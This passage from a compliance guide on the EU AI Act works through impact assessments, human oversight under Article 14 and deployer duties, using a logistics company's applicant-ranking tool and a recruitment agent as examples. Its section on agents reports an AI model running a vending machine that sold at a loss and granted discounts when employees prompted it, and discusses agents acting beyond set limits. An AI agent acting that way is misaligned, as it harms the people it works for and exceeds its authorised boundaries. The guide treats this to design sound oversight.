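The logistics company does not need an assessment because it is a private employer. A city council using the same ranking tool would need one, even though a rejected driver loses the same chance of a job in both cases. There is a case for the distinction, because fundamental rights bind public bodies more directly and the duty would otherwise reach very many employers. But it leaves applicants to private companies with less protection, and equal-treatment and data protection law only partly make up the difference.

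The company's position could also change if it won a contract to drive patients to hospital. Recital 96 of the Act includes healthcare among its examples of public services, so the company might become a private entity providing a public service. Article 27 does not expressly limit the duty to systems used in that service, so the hiring tool might need an assessment as well.

#### The link to data protection

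The fundamental rights impact assessment often overlaps with the data protection impact assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows the original rule, under which the former "shall complement" the latter. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a more practical rule that lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in. *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text.

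The bank can therefore describe its lending process once, but it still has to cover anything the data protection assessment leaves out, such as how often it uses the system. A cross-reference may become inaccurate if someone later revises the document it points to, so the bank should cite a dated version and check both documents whenever either changes.

The logistics company can naturally describe the context in its data protection assessment, which already has to describe the processing and assess the risks to people. Adding frequency of use, peaks and complaints would bring the assessment close to what Article 27 requires.

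#### The official template

The AI Office wrote the draft template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission, the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers who must carry out an assessment and when. The Commission invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will be available.

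Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes free software from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each right affected. DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments, and starts with a shared description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. A bank could use either tool to prepare, but it would have to transfer its answers to the official template, so it should collect the facts before worrying about the format.

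### When to review the description

Article 27 requires updates only from the deployers it covers. Everyone else can use the list of triggers for reassessment in ISO/IEC 42005. The list in the final draft, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes changes in the intended use or users, the data, the system's performance, the operational environment, the law, the people affected, and the places where the organisation works. Under the draft, organisations "should consider" reassessment in these cases and should carry it out before making the change. CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's summary, describes reassessment as "required", which is too strong for a guidance standard.

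Applied to the ranking tool, the triggers could look like this:

| Change | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New country | The company hires for a warehouse in Poland | Results on Polish applications, the meaning of local certificates, and national employment law |
| New group of applicants | A campaign attracts people returning to work after a long break | Whether the test data include such people, and how the tool ranks them |
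| New data source | Applications arrive through a job board with fewer questions | Whether the same person gets the same score through both routes |
| New use of the score | Depot managers use it to choose who gets a permanent contract | Whether the purpose has changed, which can have legal consequences; the use stops until compliance staff decide |
| New users | Agency staff help with the October peak | Training, access and the time available for reading |
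| New version of connected software | The supplier updates the applicant database | Scores for a fixed set of test applications before and after the update |
| New line of business | The company wins a contract for patient transport | Whether Article 27 now applies |

The head of recruitment will hear about some of these changes only if other departments report them. The team that opens new sites has no reason to think of a ranking tool, so its checklist should include a question about the tool. The same applies to the staff who buy job advertisements and those who update the applicant database.

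Gradual changes are harder to catch. Suppose the tool gives a high score to 80% of suitable applicants with domestic licences, but only 50% of those with foreign licences. At launch, people with foreign licences make up 5% of suitable applicants, so the overall rate is 78.5%. Three years later they make up 20%, and the overall rate has fallen by only 4.5 percentage points, to 74%. But among every 1,000 suitable applicants, the number with foreign licences who get a low score has risen from 25 to 100.

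An alarm on overall accuracy might never go off in this case. Drift detection, one of the checks Buscemi and colleagues list, monitors changes in the distribution of the data. Every three months, the ranking tool's developers could simply compare the mix of licences, languages and application routes with the mix in the test data. The company would decide in advance what change triggers a review, for example a doubling of any group's share. It would also need to check low-scoring applications regularly, because the mix alone cannot show how well the tool treats each group.

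A review does not have to lead to a new version of the tool. For the warehouse in Poland, the company could have local recruiters judge a few hundred applications blind and compare their judgments with the tool's ranking. Until that comparison is finished, the developers should leave Polish vacancies out of the tool's menu, and the recruiters in Poland should read the applications themselves.

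## Documenting human oversight measures

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the context in which people use a high-risk system. For the ranking tool, that context includes up to 20 open vacancies in October and ten recruiters who together have 50 hours a week to read applications. The file has to describe what these recruiters can notice and correct in that time, and which errors they will probably miss.

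### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 14(1) (Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act), the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must include suitable interface tools. The Act does not define "effectively", so the company needs its own measure of success, such as recruiters catching at least eight of ten errors that the developers planted in a test list.

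Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. If the developers know that the tool underrates foreign licences, they should fix the tool. A warning in the instructions would leave recruiters to correct for a known defect manually for each applicant.

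Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might build in a switch that turns off the ranking and specify that the deployer's recruiters must read ten low-ranked applications. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before launch, so it cannot just write that the customer "must ensure appropriate oversight". The logistics company is both provider and deployer, so its head of recruitment should check that measures aren't left to recruiters only because nobody had time to build them into the system.

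Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Recruiters know that nobody has tested the tool on lorry drivers, and they can see when nearly everyone gets the same score |
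| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds recruiters that a low rank is not a finding that someone is unsuitable |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Recruiters know that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A recruiter can invite the applicant in 90th place without asking anyone |
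| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A recruiter can switch off the ranking for a vacancy and see the applications in random order |

For automation bias, the Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of it, and awareness may not change what they do. Their power to override also depends on how managers treat overrides, as well as on the software. If recruiters have to explain to their manager every departure from the system's list but not decisions to follow it, many will probably follow it.

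Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two stewards must each check the match before anyone turns the visitor away, and Article 12 requires the logs to identify both stewards. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

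The ranking tool does not identify anyone biometrically, so the Act does not require a second person to check its results. If the company wants a second check anyway, it should follow the Act's rule for biometric identification and have the two recruiters check separately, because a second recruiter who can see the first one's verdict adds little.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

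At the logistics company, a recruiter must choose an applicant before an interview invitation goes out. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains why this does not by itself mean that the tool has human oversight.

One way to classify people involved in an automated decision is by their causal role. Someone takes part in a decision if the process cannot produce a result without them, as when software waits for a click on "approve". Someone supervises if the process would finish without them, but they can stop it, change it or override the result. An established scale of automation places required approval and a time-limited veto at neighbouring levels, although they work very differently. If the person does not respond, software that needs approval does nothing, while software that allows a veto goes ahead.

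Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks. Someone who approves 300 items a day without judging any of them is not overseeing the process, even though it requires their approval.

Approval can still prevent mistakes, but the logistics company uses it in the wrong place. Recruiters approve only invitations, so they can catch a poor applicant whom the tool has ranked too high but not a good one whom it has ranked too low. Nobody consciously decides not to invite the applicant in 140th place, so nobody approves that decision.

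Baum and Laux do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms, and an authority might well accept that a diligent recruiter who reads every application is an overseer. Either way, the file should state which errors the person is there to catch and how they would come across them.

Human oversight can correct a particular error only if it happens before the output takes effect. A review of last month's logs may improve later rankings, but it does not help applicants whom recruiters have already passed over.

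Often the only plausible overseer is someone who already takes part in the decision. A recruiter who picks applicants from the system's list, for example, must also question that list, which is hard to do well. Baum and Laux propose adding supervision elsewhere in the organisation, for instance by having compliance staff look for patterns across vacancies. They also propose designing the system to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

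They also warn that people may come to depend on a system in their own thinking, so that they could no longer reach the same judgement without it. After a year with the tool, recruiters may give a forklift certificate exactly the weight it has in the tool's scoring. Judging some applications without seeing the scores would help them keep their own view, though it cannot undo the influence the tool has already had.

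Nominal participation is also a weak defence under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. Baum and Laux point to *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score on which lenders relied heavily could itself be an automated decision. If the logistics company's recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, a rejected applicant could argue that the tool made the decision.

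### Where the measures go in the file

The Act requires the provider to record the oversight measures in three places. The head of recruitment has something to supply for each.

| Place | What the Act requires | What the head of recruitment supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the measures needed, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output | The time available for each application, the point after which nobody can reverse an error, and what an error costs the applicant |
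| Technical documentation, Annex IV, point 3 | A detailed account of how people monitor and control the system, including the measures, next to its limits, risks and accuracy for particular groups | Who may overrule the ranking, who may stop the tool, and what happens to open vacancies when it stops |
| Instructions for use, Article 13(3)(d) | The measures, including the technical ones that help people interpret the output | The order of work: what to read, what to record and whom to tell, in words that recruiters use themselves |

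Point 2(e) requires reasons, not just a list of features. The documentation should also cover measures that the company considered and rejected. For example, the company might have wanted two recruiters to read each of the 40 applications per vacancy that its stated conditions require. At six minutes per reading, that takes eight hours per vacancy, or 160 hours a week in October, when the team has 50 hours available. An inspector can then check the arithmetic and see why the company chose something else.

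Even with one reader per application, the team can handle only 12 vacancies a week under the stated conditions. The head of recruitment has to record that figure in the file and then either find more readers for October or use the tool for fewer vacancies.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on the dates in the hiring process. Suppose recruiters send the invitations three days after the closing date and fill the last interview slot a week later. In the first three days, a recruiter can correct a low rank without any loss to the applicant. During the following week, a correction helps only if a slot is still free, and after that the applicant has to wait for another vacancy. These dates determine whether a daily, weekly or monthly check is any use to applicants, and the software team could not work them out from the code.

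The entry on overruling the system should name job roles and state what each may do without permission. "Recruiters can override the ranking" is vague. It would be clearer to write that any recruiter may invite an applicant regardless of rank or switch off the ranking for one vacancy, and that the head of recruitment or compliance may suspend the tool altogether.

If the tool relies on a supplier's language model, the developers may be unable to learn enough about the model to explain the tool's scores. Punzi and colleagues warn that such gaps make it harder for the deployer to maintain meaningful oversight. If the three answers displayed beside each score only approximate what influenced it, the assessment and the instructions should both make this clear.

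### A worked entry for the ranking tool

The entry below covers the oversight measures for one use, ranking applicants for warehouse and van driver vacancies. The last column is as important as the others because it shows which risks remain despite the measures.

| Risk | Measure | Who carries it out | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good applicant ranks low and nobody reads the application | The tool draws ten applications at random from below 30th place and shows them without rank or score | The recruiter for the vacancy, before sending invitations | A log of the ten applications, when the recruiter opened them and the recruiter's judgement of each | With 200 applicants, a particular low-ranked person has about a 6% chance of being in the sample |
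| Recruiters trust the ranking more than it deserves | An exercise with planted errors in a test copy of the tool | Developers prepare it; all recruiters take part before first use and once a year | The share of planted errors that each recruiter finds | People look harder when they know it is an exercise |
| The tool underrates a group, such as people with foreign licences | A monthly comparison of the recruiters' judgements of the random sample with the tool's scores | A member of compliance staff outside recruitment, who may suspend the tool | The monthly figures and the decision taken on them | Small groups may take months to show up, and the check comes too late for past applicants |
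| A recruiter notices an error but leaves it | Recruiters may invite anyone without approval; the tool asks for a reason from a short list | The recruiter for the vacancy | A log of each override and its reason | A month without overrides may mean a good ranking or inattentive recruiters |
| The tool produces implausible rankings | A switch turns off the ranking for a vacancy and puts the applications in random order | Any recruiter; the head of recruitment decides when to restart | A test of the switch with every new version, and a log of its use | Invitations that recruiters have already sent remain valid |

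The 6% in the first row is the ten sampled applicants divided by the 170 ranked below 30th place. If the tool has wrongly placed five excellent applicants among those 170, the sample will include at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. The measure therefore does little to protect an individual applicant. It is much better at revealing patterns, because after 50 vacancies the company will have 500 judgements that recruiters made without seeing a score.

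Recruiters will still know that these ten applicants ranked low. The developers could mix the ten with the top 30 and hide the ranks until the recruiter has judged all 40. That would be a stronger check, but recruiters would no longer start at the top of the list, so the company would have to change its statement of intended purpose.

#### "A human reviews all outputs"

An inspector could not test the sentence "a human reviews all outputs", which many companies would be tempted to use instead of the whole table. It does not identify the human, and "outputs" could mean the list, each score or each invitation. It also omits what happens when the reviewer disagrees, and because it specifies no risk, nobody can judge whether the review would reduce one.

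It is probably also untrue. Suppose each vacancy attracts 200 applications and "outputs" means every score. In a normal week with five vacancies, the recruiters would have three minutes for each of 1,000 applications. In October they would have 45 seconds for each of 4,000, and the logs would show which applications they never opened.

### The guide from Spain's AI agency

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a clause-by-clause guide to Article 14. It came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act's requirements together. The guide is not binding. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update it afterwards.

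The most useful idea in AESIA's guide for a business owner is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test whether people notice them. In one example, the system proposes an amount of financial aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot and correct the mistake. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

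Such an exercise provides empirical evidence that other checks lack. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks under human agency and oversight, including whether an operator can take control at any time and whether tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. They classify all seven as controls, meaning checks on processes and safeguards, rather than as empirical tests. A company could therefore pass all of them even if its recruiters never caught an error.

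AESIA expects the deployer to decide how much autonomy the system has and to document that choice. The system should log both what it proposed and what the responsible person finally did. For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises against relying on correction afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse.

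This seems to contradict Baum and Laux, who argue that good supervision may protect people better than routine approval. AESIA's advice fits its own examples, a system that proposes aid for families and an insulin pump that proposes doses. Each proposal concerns one person, and an official or doctor can accept or change it. The ranking tool proposes an order for 200 people at once, and someone can approve the top of the list without checking the bottom. The logistics company should take AESIA's concern about irreversible harm seriously, but it needs the random sample as well as the approval.

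The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers could keep. Of these, 24 are requirements documents and manuals on the subjects of other articles, such as data, logs and cybersecurity. The last eight concern oversight more directly, so they are the best place for the head of recruitment to start. Their subjects include the chosen level of autonomy, the procedure that goes with it, and how to stop the system. AESIA's separate guide on transparency covers the oversight information in the instructions for use.

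AESIA distinguishes biometric "identification" against a complete database from "recognition" within a limited group, and stresses that the Act refers to identification. But the Act's definition sets no minimum database size, so a stadium with a short list of banned fans may still be subject to the two-person rule.

### The draft standard prEN 18229

A harmonised standard on human oversight would give providers a more reliable basis than a national guide. However, the drafts have changed, and many references to them are out of date. An older catalogue entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, describes prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together, and AESIA's guide also cites it with that scope.

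The version of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) that went out for comment in May 2026 is subtitled "Logging". Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, linked it to Article 12, the Act's rule on record-keeping, and noted in June that it was not final. Transparency is now the subject of Part 2, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

A separate draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, and DIN describes it as not specific to any sector. There was no sign of a final version by early December 2026.

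A provider therefore cannot yet rely on any part of prEN 18229 for a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The logistics company can buy the draft of Part 3 and use it as a checklist, but it should record which version it used. Part 1 also matters because most of the evidence in the worked entry comes from logs. If the tool does not record when a recruiter opened an application, nobody can reconstruct the time later.

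### Systems that act in many steps

An AI agent keeps acting towards a goal, whereas the ranking tool stops once it has produced a list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews, draft rejection emails and hold a first conversation by chat. The paper treats these agents as high-risk, so Article 14 applies in full. It reported in April 2026 that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's later draft on classification covers when agents are high-risk, but providers still have to work out how people should oversee them.

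Suppose the logistics company adds an agent that texts applicants about missing answers, books interviews and closes applications that stay incomplete for 48 hours. Each closure looks reasonable. Over a month, however, most of the closures affect people who work night shifts and reply late. The abilities in Article 14(4) are hard to provide for such a system:

- Monitoring every message would take as long as writing them, while a monthly summary arrives after the agent has closed the applications.
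- Interpreting the output means following a chain of actions, in which a closure may result from a badly worded question two days earlier.
- Reversing an action may be impossible once the agent has sent a message or given the last interview slot to someone else.
- Stopping the agent halfway could leave some applicants with an interview and others waiting for a reply, so somebody has to define what a "safe state" is.

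Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. They open with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees prompted it, and the business had lost money by the end of the month. A single discount would hardly have alarmed a supervisor. Better models and oversight tools greatly improved the results in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

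#### Limits set in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight work before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down the conditions under which the agent may act, inspects what it did and revises the conditions. People can still intervene while the agent is running, and the conditions determine when it has to ask them to. The paper divides these conditions into four parts, which the logistics company could fill in as follows.

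| Part | Entry for the recruitment agent | How the company could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Complete the applications and fill the interview slots; if the two conflict, wait for missing answers | Compare how long the agent waited with how many slots were still free |
| Authorisation boundaries | May send reminders and book slots; may not close or reject an application, or change the job requirements | Instruct a test copy to reject someone and confirm that the software blocks it |
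| Considerations | People who work nights or write in a second language should have the same chance to answer | Compare completion rates by reply time and language every week |
| Escalation triggers | Hand over to a recruiter when someone mentions a disability, gives contradictory answers or has not replied after two reminders | Run test conversations that contain each trigger |

The boundaries and triggers belong in the description of oversight measures under Annex IV, point 3, and the reasons for them belong in the assessment under point 2(e). The instructions for use should describe for recruiters what a handover looks like and how quickly they have to respond.

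The head of recruitment can write most of the middle column, since it consists of decisions about how to treat applicants. The developers then have to enforce the limits. Telling an agent not to reject anyone is weaker than giving it an account that cannot send rejections, and Nannini and colleagues likewise want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the generative model. They also advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

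Written conditions make it easier to find out what went wrong. If the agent closes applications too early, the head of recruitment may never have written the limit, the software may have been unable to represent it, the agent may have failed to follow it, or nobody may have inspected the logs. Recruitment would be responsible for a missing limit or an unread log, and the developers for a limit that the software did not enforce.

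Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14(4). They match its features to the abilities to monitor, interpret, override and stop, but match none to automation bias. This gap matters because the inspection relies partly on the agent's own justifications for what it did, and a plausible one may persuade a busy recruiter. Inspectors should therefore also check records of outcomes that the agent did not write, such as who completed an application and who got an interview.

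The paper warns that carefully kept conditions and inspection records can end up being only for show. It also leaves open whether a customer who writes such conditions for a purchased agent might substantially modify it and become its provider. This question doesn't affect the logistics company if it builds the agent itself.

They say current agents do not yet meet the approach's more demanding requirements, and they recommend postponing high-risk uses where effective oversight depends on those requirements. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The logistics company could start with an agent that only sends reminders, and leave bookings and closures to its recruiters until tests show that the agent stays within its limits.

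## Putting human oversight into operation

The provider's file describes the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to carry them out. The logistics company must train its recruiters and tell staff about the tool before launching it in January 2028. In May 2026 the European Commission was still planning guidelines on deployers' duties, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). For now, companies have to interpret most of Article 26's terms themselves.

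### Following the instructions

Article 26(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions. The head of recruitment could go through the stated conditions one by one and decide how to enforce each, since emailing the instructions to recruiters would hardly be enough. The software can block ranking for a vacancy with fewer than 50 applications, and it can hold back invitations until the recruiter has opened the first 30 applications and the ten random ones. It cannot check that the recruiter read them properly, so that condition also depends on the recruiter having enough time.

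A company that writes its own instructions may be tempted to change them when they become inconvenient. The head of recruitment might want to cut the number of applications staff must read for each vacancy from 40 to 25, because the team only has time for 25. The company would then be following its instructions again as deployer, but as provider it would have weakened a measure against a known risk. The developers and compliance staff would have to reassess that risk before the company changed the instructions.

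Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures. The head of recruitment can therefore decide who reads the random sample and on which day, but cannot skip the sample in a busy week.

Some parts of Article 26 do not apply to the company. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU database, and police forces generally need authorisation to use biometric identification to search recordings for a suspect. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

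### Competence, training and support

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Overseers must therefore be individual people, not a department or a second AI system, though software may help them choose which cases to check. The head of recruitment should keep a list of named overseers, with the date each completed training and a deputy for absences.

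The Act does not define the four terms. Competence should at least mean that overseers can judge a case without the tool. Someone who has never hired a driver can hardly tell whether a low rank for an applicant with a foreign licence is a mistake. The company could give each new overseer 20 applications without scores and compare their ratings with those of experienced recruiters.

Training should cover this particular tool, including the jobs it was tested on, its known errors and how to override it. Overseers need a shorter session whenever a new version behaves differently. Support means enough time to read, a developer who answers questions, and managers who accept the results.

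#### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 imposes a separate and much broader duty that already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Osborne Clarke's copy shows that they must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

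In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to member states, the European Commission proposed replacing the original duty with encouragement, objecting that the duty was vague but still enforceable by fines. It had considered keeping the duty without sanctions but thought this would probably undermine its aim. The legislators kept a binding duty in a weaker form, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as an "obligation of means", meaning that a company has to make an effort but does not answer for the result. According to Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they weakened it because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

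The change does not lower the standard for overseers. Article 26(2) requires them to have the necessary training. If a company offered a course and half its recruiters skipped it, the company might satisfy Article 4 but could not assign oversight to that half. In a January 2026 presentation of its proposal, the European Commission told member states that Article 26(2) "continues to apply for high-risk deployers", and the final law left that provision unchanged. Overseers should also have "an adequate level of AI literacy" under *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

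The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* predate the amendment but remain useful for planning a course. They warn that relying on the instructions for use, or asking staff to read them, may be "ineffective and insufficient". According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission also counts contractors and service providers among the people who need AI literacy. The agency recruiters who help in October therefore need training in September.

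### Who may overrule the tool

An overseer has authority only if a decision to overrule the tool takes effect. Recruiters can already override the ranking without anyone's approval, but the company could add two rules to protect their decisions and those of compliance staff:

- A depot manager who disagrees with a recruiter's override may reverse it only after reading the application, and must record the reason under their own name.
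- If compliance staff have suspended the tool, the head of recruitment may not restart it alone.

Depot managers are usually senior to recruiters and want their vacancies filled. Without a limit on when managers can reverse recruiters' decisions, a manager who prefers the software's list might overrule a recruiter who has rejected it.

Article 26 contains no explicit protection for overseers against pressure to agree with the AI system. Its requirement that they have authority and support arguably implies some protection, since a recruiter who gets a poor appraisal for overriding too often has little real authority. Much of the pressure will probably be indirect. If the company pays bonuses for filling vacancies quickly, a recruiter loses time toward the bonus with each six-minute review but loses nothing by wrongly rejecting a candidate.

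The company should therefore leave override counts out of appraisals and bonuses, and protect reading time from other tasks. It should also make agreeing and disagreeing with the tool equally easy. The tool prompts recruiters for a reason when they override it, so it should prompt them for an equally short one when they leave out an applicant from the random sample.

Article 2(11) of the Act allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection than the Act does. An agreement with the union could, for example, forbid managers to use the tool's logs in disciplinary proceedings. Article 87 also extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to recruiters who report a breach of the Act. This protection helps in a serious dispute but does little for a recruiter whose manager shows displeasure at every override.

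### How many cases recruiters can review

The ranking tool does not propose rejections. Proposing them in a later version, with a recruiter confirming each one, would be a new purpose and need a new assessment. The assessment should include a calculation of how much the recruiters can review.

In a normal week, the company receives 1,000 applications, and the new version proposes to reject 900 of them. The recruiters have 50 hours in total and spend 20 of them on the other 100 applicants, which leaves 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, for the proposed rejections.

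1. Spread over all 900 proposals, 1,800 minutes gives two minutes each.
2. A real review takes six minutes, so the recruiters can properly review only 300.
3. Suppose 45 of the 900 proposals are wrong. If they are spread evenly, 15 of them are among the 300.
4. If recruiters catch 60% of the wrong proposals they review, they correct nine, and 36 wrong rejections stand.

The number of wrong proposals corrected is the total number of wrong proposals times the share reviewed times the share of errors that reviewers catch: 45 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 9. The table shows what happens when the company changes one part of the arrangement.

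| Arrangement | Weekly hours on proposals | Proposals reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 300 of 900 | 9 | 36 |
| Twice the review time | 60 | 600 of 900 | 18 | 27 |
| Enough time to review everything | 90 | 900 of 900 | 27 | 18 |
| The tool proposes only 300 rejections | 30, plus 60 to read the other 600 applications | 300 of 300 | 9 | 6, plus any mistakes recruiters make in the other 600 |
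| Recruiters review the likeliest errors first | 30 | 300 of 900 | 18 | 27 |

Reviewing everything triples the review hours and still leaves 18 errors, because recruiters miss 40% of the errors in what they review. If the developers halved the tool's error rate instead, 18 errors would also remain, but the review hours would not increase. The company should therefore improve the tool as far as it can before hiring more reviewers.

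Of the options in the table, limiting the tool to 300 proposals leaves the fewest errors, but it takes 90 hours too, because someone still has to decide about the other 600 applicants. Recruiters may judge those applications more independently, since they have no proposal to agree with. The comparison depends on how many mistakes recruiters make without the tool, which the company would have to measure.

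The last row assumes that 30 of the 45 errors are among the 300 cases the recruiters choose, such as people with foreign licences or scores just below the cut-off. Choosing cases this way achieves as much as doubling the review time. However, if recruiters look only where they expect errors, they will never discover a new kind. They could keep 60 of the 300 reviews for randomly chosen cases, which would correct about 16 errors instead of 18.

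Two-minute reviews may also be good enough. If recruiters spent two minutes on each of the 900 proposals and caught 20% of the errors, they would correct nine, as many as in the starting arrangement. The company cannot tell which method works better until it has tested both.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the human in the loop needs "a real job" and that oversight should cost a little up front and save a great deal later. The first point is right, but the cost may not be small for a company that handles so many applications, since ninety hours a week is more than two full-time jobs. The savings from fewer wrong rejections also go mostly to the applicants.

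### Telling workers and applicants

The company must inform affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the tool. Most people the tool ranks do not work for the company, but some do, such as a warehouse worker who applies for a driver job. It is less clear whether the recruiters count as affected workers. The tool does not rank them, but it records how long they read and how often they disagree with it, so the company should inform them as well. National law may also require consultation with the works council.

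Article 26(11) requires the company to tell applicants that they are subject to the system, but does not prescribe when or how. The obvious place for this notice is the application form, where people can read it before they apply. The notice could explain that software sets the reading order, that recruiters read the first 30 applications and ten others, and how to ask for a second look. That would be more honest than saying "A recruiter makes the final decision", which would mislead applicants because recruiters never open most of the applications.

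Second looks also help the company find errors it would otherwise miss. If 5% of the 160 applicants whose applications nobody has read asked for a second look, recruiters would read eight more applications per vacancy, which would take 48 minutes. Confident applicants may be more likely to ask, so these requests cannot replace the random sample.

### Measuring whether overseers catch errors

Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, to pass information to the provider. When those instructions include human oversight, the deployer also needs to know whether the overseers notice errors.

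The override rate, the share of outputs that people change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is ambiguous by itself. A low rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is paying attention, and a high rate could mean that recruiters are alert or that they distrust the tool without good reason.

Test cases with known answers remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose two recruiters each review 50 proposed rejections in a test copy of the new version, and ten of the proposals are wrong.

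| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals overridden | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Right proposals overridden | 2 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Override rate | 16% | 16% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-override rate | 5% | 17.5% |

The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that the recruiter overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of correct proposals they override. Each recruiter overrode eight proposals, but the first found six errors and the second only one.

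Even the first recruiter's overrides would mostly be mistaken in live use. If 15 of 300 reviewed proposals are wrong, a team with the first recruiter's rates would correct nine of them and also override about 14 that are right. A manager who looked only at the overrides might conclude that the recruiters should trust the tool more. That would probably be a bad decision, because a false override leads at most to an unnecessary interview for the company, while a missed error can keep a suitable applicant from getting the job.

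These tests have limits. Someone has to establish the right answers, for instance two experienced recruiters judging each application separately. If the company drops the cases they disagree on, the test becomes easier than the real work. Errors are also four times as common in the test as in live use, so recruiters taking the test may expect them more.

Ten errors are also too few to measure one recruiter's detection rate precisely. A recruiter who finds six of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. If ten recruiters review different cases and together find 60 of 100 errors, the range for the team narrows to roughly 50–70%. The figures are therefore better for judging the team and its training than for comparing individuals, which is another reason to leave them out of appraisals.

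Fifty reviews take five hours, which is all of a recruiter's reading time for a week, so the company should spread them over the year and schedule some at the end of a long reading session. Baum and colleagues, drawing on research into supervisory control, describe monitoring as the part of supervision that people find hardest to keep doing well, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. If detection falls sharply after an hour, shorter sessions would help more than another training course.

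### Logs that show a review took place

A log entry that reads "rejection confirmed, 14:32" proves only that someone clicked a button. Janssen (2026) explains in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a person could have intervened only if they had authority at that moment and enough time to use it. A log that records neither cannot show whether they could have intervened, however well the company protects it against tampering.

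For the ranking tool, the record of each review could contain the following:

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
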